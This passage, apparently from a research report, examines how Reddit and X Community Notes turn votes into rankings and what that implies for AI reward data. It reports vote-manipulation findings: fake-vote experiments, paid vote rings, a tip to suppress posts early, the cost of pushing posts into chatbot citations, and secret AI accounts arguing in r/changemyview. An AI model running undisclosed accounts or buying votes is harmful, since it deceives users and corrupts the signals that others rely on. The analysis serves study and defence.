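The blockchains recorded who voted, with how many tokens and for what pay, but no separate judgment of which posts or AI answers deserved to win. Li and Palanisamy found that Steemit authors with more tokens tended to earn more. This could be because they bought votes, because popular authors kept the tokens they had earned, or because the richest authors wrote the best posts.

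Steemit also did not run an equal-weighted version of the site alongside the real one. Reddit can't stand in for that version, because it differs from Steemit in its users, its moderators and its lack of cash payouts as well as in its voting rule. Researchers have to change something at random to find out how a vote affects later votes, or whether a popular post is popular because it is good.

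## Field experiments and records from Reddit and similar voting sites

On Reddit and a similar site, researchers added one fake upvote or downvote to each of thousands of randomly chosen posts and comments, then compared their final scores with those of items left alone. One vote could make a measurable difference because these sites show the score to later voters, and Reddit also uses it to decide what those voters see.

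### How Reddit turns votes into rank and karma

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators. A registered user can vote a post or comment up or down once, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Reddit has published a formula for its "hot" ranking of posts. For a post with a positive score, it is

rank = log₁₀(score) + t / 45,000

where t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. A post's rank value doesn't shrink as the post ages. As Miller explains in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, newer posts simply start with higher values. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 points ranks level with one that has 10 points and is 12.5 hours younger.

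The logarithm makes the first few votes the most powerful. Going from 1 point to 2 lifts a post as much as being 3 hours and 46 minutes newer, while going from 100 to 101 has the effect of about three minutes. Reddit counts every account equally, but someone who votes early has far more effect on what other people see.

*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes Reddit's r/popular feed as sorted by a hot score, probably based on recency, upvotes and the rate of comments, together with some measures of quality.

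Comments follow a different rule, the "best" ordering, which in its published form sorts them by the lower end of an 80% confidence interval for the share of voters who approve. This cautious estimate starts low and rises as favourable votes accumulate.

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Value used for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.85 |

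A new comment starts with one point, as in the first row. An upvote then raises its ranking score to 0.55, while a downvote lowers it to 0.16, and this difference can decide whether anyone scrolls far enough to read it.

The karma that users earn from these votes gives them no extra voting weight, but many subreddits hold back posts from accounts that have little of it. Reddit's own filters also record karma. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes internal notes that Reddit accidentally showed to a moderator about five years earlier. For a removed comment, the notes listed the account's age, its karma, the number of reports against it and a spam score.

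Approval also seems to motivate people. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of 11 million posts, found that users who received positive feedback later posted more often and scored higher. A fake vote could therefore affect what people write next, as well as how Reddit ranks what they have already written.

### Experiments with a single fake vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran the first of these experiments on a news site that they could not name for legal reasons. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some comments a fake upvote, gave others a fake downvote and left the rest alone. A fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After a fake downvote, other users cast enough upvotes to offset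 it.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a larger test on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and assigned it at random to receive an upvote, a downvote or nothing. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. A second program did the same with new comments on a fast-rising post.

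| | Muchnik and colleagues' comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average final score after a fake upvote | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
| Average final score after a fake downvote | No lasting change | −5% | −37% |

The 11% gain was very uneven across posts. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) reported in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, using the same data, that more than half of all posts finished with 2 points or fewer and that a fake upvote did not change the median score. The gain came from the minority of posts that became popular. Upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely than untouched ones to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000, though the second figure is uncertain because so few posts get that far.

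The three groups of posts were almost equal in size, as expected when a program assigns posts at random with equal odds. But Glenski and Weninger recorded 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 untouched ones. Chance would rarely make groups of this size differ by more than a few hundred, so something else must have affected which comments entered the data, and it may have distorted the results too. Their tests also gave conflicting results on whether upvoted comments differed from untouched ones. Rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to a few huge scores, showed a difference. The 37% drop is therefore weaker evidence than the results for posts.

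Other researchers have used more than one vote. Carman, Koerber and colleagues studied boosting whole threads in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (2018), and Vice reported on a project, funded by Radio Free Asia, that tried it with fake accounts. These accounts easily sent posts to the front page of r/netsec, a subreddit about computer security. They did less well in the much busier r/worldnews, but could still lower a post's score from 70 points to 30. The researchers advised anyone suppressing a post to start as soon as possible, before it gathers points.

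### Why upvotes and downvotes had different effects

The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied sorted comments by time, so a fake vote changed the score readers saw next to a comment but not its position on the page. Altered scores in either direction led more people to vote, and users of the site tended to vote up. The extra voters therefore helped to correct the fake downvotes, but they pushed comments with a fake upvote even higher.

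On Reddit, a fake vote also changes who sees the item. Glenski and Weninger think this explains most of the gain for posts, because a higher-ranked post reaches more people and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. It could also explain why Reddit users did not vote downvoted comments back up. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread one early downvote could hide a comment from users who might have upvoted it. Glenski and Weninger did not record the comments' positions, so they could not test this explanation.

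Results from the two sites suggest that a crowd can correct an unfair downvote only if it still sees the item. But the sites also differed in other ways. On the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, users could mark each other as friends or enemies, and upward herding depended on both these ties and the topic. No experiment has compared the two sorting rules on the same site with the same fake votes.

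### What herding does to an average

On Reddit, the genuine votes alone came out 11% higher after a fake upvote, so some genuine voters were in effect repeating it. If they had voted independently, the fake upvote would have added one point and had no further effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the Reddit result path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends on the order in which votes arrived.

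The earlier formula for correlated judges shows how much this could reduce the effective number of voters. If any two voters' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, 100 voters would be equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and a crowd of any size would be equivalent to at most 10. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because the vote experiments didn't measure this correlation.

Experiments with music show how path dependence affects a whole ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an online music market in which some listeners could see what others had downloaded. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) reports that visible downloads made the most popular songs even more popular. They also made it harder to predict which songs these would be, because the winners varied more from one run to the next. Even so, the researchers say in a passage quoted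 in Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but "almost any other result is possible".

Hidden scores can still influence raters if the order of the list reveals them. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people rated the same kind of material in different orders. Sorting by popularity gave very inconsistent outcomes, because small early differences grew. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of dull material.

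Herding also biases methods such as Dawid-Skene, which could give more weight to a rater who copies the visible score than to one who reads carefully and sometimes disagrees.

### Few votes and many missed posts

Early votes would matter less if more people voted. Glenski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote, though their data didn't measure this directly. The 2016 paper says only that the number is very small, but it does report that most comments never received any votes.

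Reddit misses good posts because so few users vote. In 2013, Eric Gilbert examined links in the picture subreddit r/pics and found that users had overlooked 52% of the most popular ones when they were first submitted. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that these links became wildly popular on the second or third attempt, so dullness doesn't explain why they failed at first. Olson cautions that r/pics is not representative of Reddit as a whole.

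Gilbert's 52% figure includes only links that eventually succeeded. It omits good links that failed once and were never resubmitted, so the true share of missed links may be higher. But the second attempt was not always the same post, and Nieman Lab lists some of Gilbert's other possible explanations, including the time of day and a better title.

Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, was not very worried. He told Nieman Lab that Reddit exists for its readers, not for the people who submit links, and that a link that catches on at the third attempt is not necessarily a problem. That is reasonable for a site with more good posts than anyone could read, because a reader who misses one sees another instead. It would be a poor attitude to take to reward data, where a low score on a good answer trains the reward model to rate such answers as bad, and the model trained with it then learns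 to avoid writing them.

### The trade in votes and old accounts

Because a few early votes can have a large effect, people sell them. One marketing agency quoted about $1,300 a month for "unlimited conversation and vote manipulation", according to The Hustle's *#Fakecomments*. The agency said it hired Reddit users with old accounts in good standing. Karma and age are supposed to show that an account belongs to a genuine member, so they give the account resale value.

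Chatbots have made such manipulation more rewarding. Reddit is one of the sources they cite most often, as Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes, so a planted recommendation can reach people who never visit the site. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at $0.02 and the cost of lifting a planted post into the vote range of posts that chatbots quote at about 40 cents, or 20 votes. This estimate combines a seller's advertised price with a study of which posts chatbots quote, and it assumes that Reddit doesn't remove the votes.

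Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day, PPC Land reported. Reddit had about 121 million daily users in 2025, so that is roughly one revoked vote per day for every 60 users. The figure counts only the fake votes Reddit caught. Judging whether manipulation is getting better or worse would also require the total number of votes and an estimate of the fakes that got through.

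An earlier case shows that some accounts do get through. Reddit looked for accounts run by Russia's troll factory and concluded that seven with significant karma had "made it past our defenses", according to a statement quoted in DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*. Seven is a small number for a site of Reddit's size, but again it includes only the accounts that Reddit found.

### AI-run accounts and checks for humans

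Language models have made convincing fake accounts much less work to run. The Washington Post (2025) reported in April that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts in r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The university confirmed that one of the project's four studies had put chatbots into online forums. An AI account that can hold a conversation can also earn karma, and so pass filters that rely on it.

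Reddit responded on 25 March 2026 by announcing new labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, and selective checks that an account belongs to a human (PPC Land, 2026). The company was already removing an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Recho's *Reddit Launches Human Verification to Combat Bot Crisis*, a marketing blog post, says that the rival voting site Digg had shut down two weeks earlier because it could not control its bots.

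Reddit asks only accounts that seem "fishy" to verify that they are human, so most users will never face a check, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Users can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a login stored on their own device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The company was also considering World ID, a system that scans people's faces. Users may still write posts with AI unless a subreddit forbids it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*.

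A passkey or a face scan on someone's own phone shows at most that a person was there at that moment, not that they have only one account or that nobody paid for the vote. Idena's puppeteers got past stricter checks by paying real people to take them. Selective checks also depend on spotting suspicious behaviour, and Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* that people on Reddit post repetitively too, by hand or with partial automation. A repetition filter will therefore stop some humans, and could miss an AI account that varies what it writes.

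Reddit uses language models to find coordinated fake activity that older systems missed. In July 2026 it reported that this stopped about 25,000 spam posts and comments each day and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% over the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). These figures cover posts and comments, so they don't show how well the same tools catch fake votes.

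### Hiding and blurring the score

If visible scores cause herding, hiding them should reduce it. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. Tausczik and Cupani looked at 226 subreddits about software and data science between November 2018 and April 2019, and matched the 34 that used this setting with 34 similar ones that did not.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
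|---|---|---|
| Posts that received a reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor-quality replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Tausczik and Cupani conclude that hidden scores make it easier to join a discussion but reduce the reward for effort, since writing code for a stranger takes longer than pasting a link. However, moderators chose whether to hide scores, and matching can't remove every difference between subreddits. The result for links is also the weakest of the four and could easily be due to chance, since they tested 13 outcomes.

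The study provides little evidence on whether hiding scores makes votes more independent, because Reddit doesn't release the timing of votes. The hiding was also limited, since half of the 34 subreddits hid scores for an hour or less, and readers could still sort comments by score and see which were ahead. Wu and Huberman, as described by Glenski and Weninger, provide more direct evidence. They compared a platform that showed earlier ratings before people voted with one that revealed them only afterwards. Where people could see earlier ratings before voting, opinions ended up either neutral or at a polarised extreme. But the platforms and their users differed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

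Reddit has also blurred its numbers to confuse spammers. During Glenski and Weninger's experiment, it showed inexact totals of upvotes and downvotes, although the difference between them was accurate. In July 2014 it replaced the totals with approximate scores. Like a secret ballot, approximate scores make it harder for someone who buys 20 votes to check that all 20 counted. However, blurring the totals doesn't weaken a fake vote that Reddit accepts. Glenski and Weninger's fake votes changed final scores while the totals were blurred.

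Reddit never reveals who cast a vote, so its users can't take revenge on individual downvoters as Steemit users did after the 2019 rule change. But this also means that readers can't notice when the same 20 accounts always vote together, and only the company can look for that pattern.

### Scoring the accounts that vote

A site can also trust some accounts more than others. Reddit gives each account a Contributor Quality Score, which moderators can use to filter posts and comments. Someone who buys an old account also gets its good score. Ignoring the votes of suspicious accounts is a crude form of reliability weighting with only two weights, 0 and 1. If the site misjudges an account slightly, this does less harm than finer weights would, but an honest user wrongly treated as suspicious loses their vote completely.

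Slashdot, an older technology news site, had users judge its raters. It gave small batches of moderation points to randomly chosen users in good standing, who used them to raise or lower comment scores. Other users then marked a sample of these ratings as fair or unfair, which Slashdot called meta-moderation. Moderators with many ratings marked unfair lost karma and with it the chance to moderate again.

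Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick analysed Slashdot's logs in 2004 and found that users generally judged the ratings fair, but that later ratings in the opposite direction offset only about half of the unfair ones. Moderators were also more likely to overlook comments that arrived late or sat deep in a thread. Checking the raters therefore helped decide who should rate in future, but it did little to correct existing errors in scores and did not solve the shortage of votes. It also relied on other Slashdot users to judge fairness, so it would have missed a prejudice that most of them shared.

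A developer can copy this by asking experienced annotators to review a random sample of labels. It can also remove or correct the labels that fail review, which Slashdot did not do.

### Karma as a token

Reddit once tried to make karma more like Steemit's tokens. In May 2020 it launched Community Points in r/CryptoCurrency and r/FortNiteBR, a video game subreddit. Each month, users received tokens in proportion to the karma they had earned there, and they could trade them. Holding more tokens gave a user more weight in polls about how to run the subreddit, but bought tokens did not count, which made it harder for a rich newcomer to buy control.

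Unlike Steemit's rule, this one separated earned voting weight from wealth. But users could still earn tokens by collecting upvotes, so fake upvotes now brought money as well as attention, and anyone who gained karma this way also gained votes in the polls. An AI developer would create a similar problem by basing raters' pay and the weight of their ratings on a score that raters could inflate for each other.

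Reddit closed Community Points in November 2023 and said the reasons were the resources the program needed and cryptocurrency regulation, so the closure is not evidence that the weighted polls made bad decisions.

### Which lessons apply to reward data

Hired annotators normally see no other ratings, so the herding in these experiments can't happen between them. Developers can keep it that way by hiding running totals, reviewers' opinions and any majority answer until a rater has finished. Tausczik and Cupani found that people put in less effort when scores are hidden, but this matters less here because annotators work for pay, not karma. The order of answers can still influence annotators. If the interface always shows the same model's answer first, a preference for the first answer will look like a preference for that model, so the developer should randomise the order.

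Solicited ratings resist organised voting and also solve the problem of missing votes. A developer can assign three raters to every comparison, including the dull ones, whereas Reddit depends on users choosing to vote.

Open feedback keeps more of Reddit's problems. Only some users press thumbs-up, and the developer can't treat silence as disapproval. Herding appears once a product shows people which answers others liked, and public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes can also be rigged. Some reward data comes directly from Reddit. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs comments on the same post and treats the higher-scoring one as the better answer, but only if it is the newer of the two. This rule prevents a comment from winning merely because it had more time to collect votes, but it doesn't remove the effect of a lucky first upvote, which a newer comment can also receive.

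A developer who has to show popularity can at least measure how much the visible count distorts ratings by repeating Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. The developer would add or remove a like at random on a small share of answers, then compare the later ratings of those answers with the ratings of the rest. The size of any difference is the size of the distortion.

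## How Community Notes scores agreement across divides, and its record in use

Community Notes lets enrolled users of X, called contributors, write short notes correcting posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Reddit, by contrast, gives a hundred upvotes from people who share one outlook the same weight as a hundred from people who usually disagree.

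### The rating model

The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to explain each one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula at its core:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is how generous raters are overall.
- iᵤ is how much more lenient this rater is than the others.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness.
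- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that runs from one side of the raters' main divide, through zero, to the other.

The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Suppose μ is 0.2, a note has a helpfulness of 0.4 and a position of 0.4, and two raters each have a leniency of 0.1. The model predicts a rating of 0.9 from the rater at position 0.5 and a rating of 0.5 from the one at −0.5. It attributes this gap to the raters' outlooks, so the gap doesn't affect the note's helpfulness score.

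X starts with nothing but the ratings and has to work out all the other numbers from them. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, there are about 9 million of these numbers, for roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits them every hour. Apart from a scaling factor, the fit minimises

Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

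The penalties keep each number close to zero unless moving it improves the fit to the ratings enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, the model attributes a note's support to position whenever either could explain it.

Nobody tells X which contributors are on the left or the right. If two groups keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, placing them at opposite ends of the scale makes the predictions more accurate. Flipping the sign of every position changes none of the predictions. The same ambiguity was a serious problem in the model by Shejole and colleagues, where a flip turned good answers into bad ones. It is harmless in Community Notes because the model has a separate term for helpfulness.

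A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5 to be eligible for display. X also runs several other checks and can withdraw a note until its status locks two weeks after it was created.

This method can estimate raters' viewpoints only if many people rate the same items. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study each judged their own conversations, so their comparisons would reveal little about who tends to disagree with whom. An AI developer who wanted to use bridging would need many raters to judge the same answers.

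### Same support, different scores

Suppose 12 raters are at position +1 and 4 are at position −1, and ignore leniency, the overall average and the penalties. The best fit then makes iₙ + fₙ equal to the first group's average rating and iₙ − fₙ equal to the second group's. The note's helpfulness, iₙ, is therefore the midpoint between the two group averages, even though the groups differ in size, and its position, fₙ, is half the difference between those averages.

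| | Support among the 12 | Support among the 4 | Overall support | Helpfulness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note backed by one side | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Note backed by both sides | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

A plain vote would rank these notes equally. The fit prefers the one with support on both sides, because it gives each member of the small group three times the weight of each member of the large one. Nobody chose that ratio. It follows from the numbers of raters on each side, and it changes from note to note. (These scores are not on the same scale as X's thresholds, since the real model first subtracts the overall average and each rater's leniency.)

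With 8 raters on each side, the simplified helpfulness score is the average of all the ratings. A note rated helpful by all 8 raters on one side and 4 on the other scores 0.75, as does a note rated helpful by 6 on each side. The score corrects for an unbalanced crowd but doesn't by itself require agreement between the sides. In a balanced crowd, only the limit on a note's position can stop a one-sided note. A developer who recruits equal numbers from each side therefore gains little from the helpfulness score and would need a separate rule against one-sided support, such as taking the lower of the two group averages.

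Extra support can lower a note's score. The helpfulness score is the predicted rating from a rater at position 0, after allowing for leniency. Suppose only two people have rated a note, at positions 0.2 and 0.6, and both gave it 0.5. The simplified fit gives it a helpfulness of 0.50. Then a rater at position 1.0 gives it a 1. The line that best fits the three ratings slopes upward toward that end, and its height at position 0 drops to 0.29. The new rating counts as evidence that the note appeals to one side.

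A single scale can also miss the divide that matters. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, warned that harmful notes could reach consensus among majority groups where politics, religion, language and caste overlap. If the fitted scale runs from left to right, raters at both ends could approve a note that slanders a small religious minority. In reward data, raters may likewise disagree most strongly about something trivial. If answer length divides them more consistently than politics does, the scoring will favor answers that appeal to both people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

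### How the penalty demands more ratings

The penalty on helpfulness also works as a minimum number of ratings. For each rating, take the part that the overall average, the rater's leniency and the two positions don't explain, called the residual. Without a penalty, a note's helpfulness would be the average of its residuals. With the penalty, Laprevotte calculates, it is

iₙ = (sum of the residuals) / (k + 8.97)

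where k is the number of ratings. It is as if every note started out with nine neutral raters who found no helpfulness in it. To reach 0.40, the average residual must be at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

| Ratings | Average residual needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

With five ratings, the requirement is 1.12, which raters of ordinary generosity cannot meet because the highest possible rating is 1. The penalty stops X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen.

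Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed all the main model's other tests but fell short on helpfulness. About a third had a high enough average residual and lacked only enough ratings. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day and 69% received none after the third, so most were never going to get enough.

Simulations by Truong and colleagues also suggest that missing ratings are a major reason the algorithm fails to publish helpful notes. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When ratings from honest raters were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it missed more than 40% in every scenario. The two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap.

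X has tried to loosen this requirement. It piloted a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 because critics said the system was slow, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025). Laprevotte describes a second model, in use since that month, that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The evidence consists of eight measures, such as the weight of support and opposition on each side. In a replay of X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Laprevotte checked the quality of the added notes using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, which are less affected by people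 who seek out notes to attack or defend. These raters found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, against 90.8% for everything X published. The volume requirement therefore screens out some weaker notes, but also many that people would have liked. A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes if X had published them.

### Which raters count

To contribute, a person must have used X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate notes. When Twitter (now X) introduced this system in 2022, it started each newcomer's Rating Impact at zero and let them write notes once it reached five. The score rises when a contributor reliably identifies which notes will end up rated helpful or not helpful.

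X also drops the ratings of people who often miss. It first scores the notes using a broad set of raters, then removes the unreliable ones and scores the notes again. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of X's documentation, gives the formula for judging a rater:

score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of the rater's valid ratings, and s is how many of them matched the note's final status. The penalty, h, is the number of notes the rater called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 30 valid ratings and 21 matches scores 0.70 and passes the cut-off of 0.66. If that person had also called one such note helpful, the score would be 0.37, and their ratings would not count in the second round. Note writers must meet further conditions, including having at least five notes rated helpful for every one rated not helpful.

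A rating is valid only if the contributor made it in the note's first 48 hours and before the note received a verdict. X publishes everyone's ratings after 48 hours, so without this rule a contributor could look up the result and copy it. Bittensor's validators copied each other's scores when they could see them.

The filter counts a rater fully or not at all, as Reddit does when it ignores votes from suspicious accounts. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for ideology. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality to the model.

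### Accuracy or conformity

X has no independent record of which notes are correct, so it scores raters by how well their ratings match the outcome that they and other raters produced. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm on the forum LessWrong, questions scoring people by how well they predict the group's decision. A contributor who knows that a note is correct, but expects most others to reject it, improves their score by rejecting it too.

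Two features reduce this pressure. A verdict usually requires support from both sides, so contributors can't reliably predict it by following their own camp. Notes that never receive a verdict don't affect anyone's score, and most notes that split the camps never receive one. A contributor can therefore defend an unpopular but accurate note on a bitterly disputed subject without lowering their score.

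But the same exemption also protects partisans. Someone can rate honestly when both sides agree and vote for their own side on every contested note without lowering their score. The filter is better at removing careless or eccentric raters than at removing disciplined partisans, whom a bridging system most needs to restrain.

The filter may also miss some careless contributors. Figures in R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by an American think tank, imply that about 71% of notes with a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026 were judged helpful. A contributor who rated every note helpful without reading it would match about 71% of the verdicts on a typical mix of notes, enough to pass the 0.66 cut-off. The penalty for approving abusive notes helps, since one such approval among 100 valid ratings would lower the contributor's score to 0.61. A developer who copied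 X's filter could fix the problem more directly by adding the deduction for chance agreement from Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule.

Agreement across camps is still better evidence of accuracy than agreement within one, because people on opposite sides share fewer mistakes. But both sides can hold the same misconception, about medicine for example, and the filter would then remove the people who were right.

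### How many notes appear, and when

Truong and colleagues report that X published 8.3% of the notes that contributors wrote between January 2021 and January 2025. The monthly share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. It has since recovered somewhat, to 10.7% (91,670 of 857,256 notes) from November 2025 to August 2026 in Laprevotte's data. Some posts attract several competing notes, so the share of posts that got a correction was higher than the share of notes published. In the period to January 2025, 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note got a correction.

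Some notes are wrong or unnecessary, so a low share isn't bad in itself. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

Published notes also arrived late, on average 26 hours after the post. For the more recent period, R Street found a median of about 6 hours from the writing of a note to its first verdict. The gap between these figures doesn't show how much faster the process became, because they start from different points and the slowest cases affect a median less than an average. Among notes that both X and Laprevotte's rule would publish, a tenth still took X more than 35 hours.

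Several studies that Laprevotte cites found that a note reduced resharing of a misleading post by 45–62%. Two of them also found that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining resharing, it cuts the total by only about a tenth. Truong and colleagues add that researchers don't fully agree on the effect, especially for posts by influential users and early in a post's spread.

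The delay matters less for reward data, because a developer doesn't usually need a label within hours and can assign more raters in the meantime.

### Are the published notes accurate?

The best evidence for bridging is the accuracy of the notes it approves. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X to be accurate. An earlier comparison found that Birdwatch, the original version of Community Notes, agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than it disagreed.

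These studies don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the bridging formula. Contributors have to cite sources, and those who write about vaccines may know the subject. Other research cited by Laprevotte found that small, politically balanced crowds can match professional fact-checkers, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from balance among the raters. A developer could get that benefit by choosing a balanced group of raters, without fitting their positions.

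The figures also don't cover misleading posts that never got a note. These posts are not a random sample, because many concern subjects on which one side refuses to accept a correction.

### Partisan raters

Contributors choose what to rate, and a study of Birdwatch by Allen, Martel and Rand, cited by Laprevotte, found that they disproportionately choose posts they disagree with. The model can discount a predictable bias like this, but it can't make up for a lack of agreement among contributors.

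A right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote totals for the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election as proof of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the claim, which the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that people and AI accounts submitted corrections to Community Notes, but none passed the rating process. DiResta supports the system because a correction from a mixed crowd can persuade people who distrust official sources, but describes the lack of corrections on intensely partisan subjects as its downside.

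Some users also try to organise the ratings. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, described one case in the Columbia Journalism Review. Contributors took about three hours to approve a note on a false post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another. The appeal may not have caused the change, since a note's status can shift as ordinary ratings come in, and only subscribers who were already contributors could have rated it.

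For reward data, the effect of a partisan veto depends on what the developer does with contested items. X can leave a post without a note, but a language model has to answer the user's question somehow. If training drops every comparison that splits the raters, the model learns nothing from them about the subjects they disagree on most.

### Contributors who give up

Most people who write a note never see it published. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, according to Truong and colleagues. Authors whose first note was published were far more likely to write again, but this doesn't prove that rejection drives people away, because people who write good first notes may be more motivated to begin with.

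Users who press thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer are more like X's volunteers than like hired annotators, because they aren't paid to keep rating and rarely learn whether their ratings made any difference. A developer who filters out most of their ratings can expect some of them to stop.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025, and YouTube has tested a similar feature. Truong and colleagues could study only X, because neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its data or algorithm.

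Meta said in 2025 that it had published 6% of the notes people had written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. At that point it began letting anyone who saw a note rate it with a thumbs up or down, which brings in more ratings but gives Meta less control over who the raters are.

By September 2026, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) treats the 50,000 as published notes and compares them with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. Much of this gap arises because Meta's software can label every duplicate once fact-checkers have debunked a claim, whereas under Community Notes each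 copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. If the 50,000 includes unpublished notes, as Meta's earlier totals seem to have done, the gap is even wider.

A Meta spokesperson gave a more favourable comparison, saying that the company labels twice as many posts per day with notes as it did under its old American fact-checking programme (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). This is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless Meta left out the automatic copies. The notes also appear on different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis checked Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. The spokesperson replied that Meta's system is newer and needs time. After the American midterm elections, a second review, *Meta's election Community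 Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), found that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

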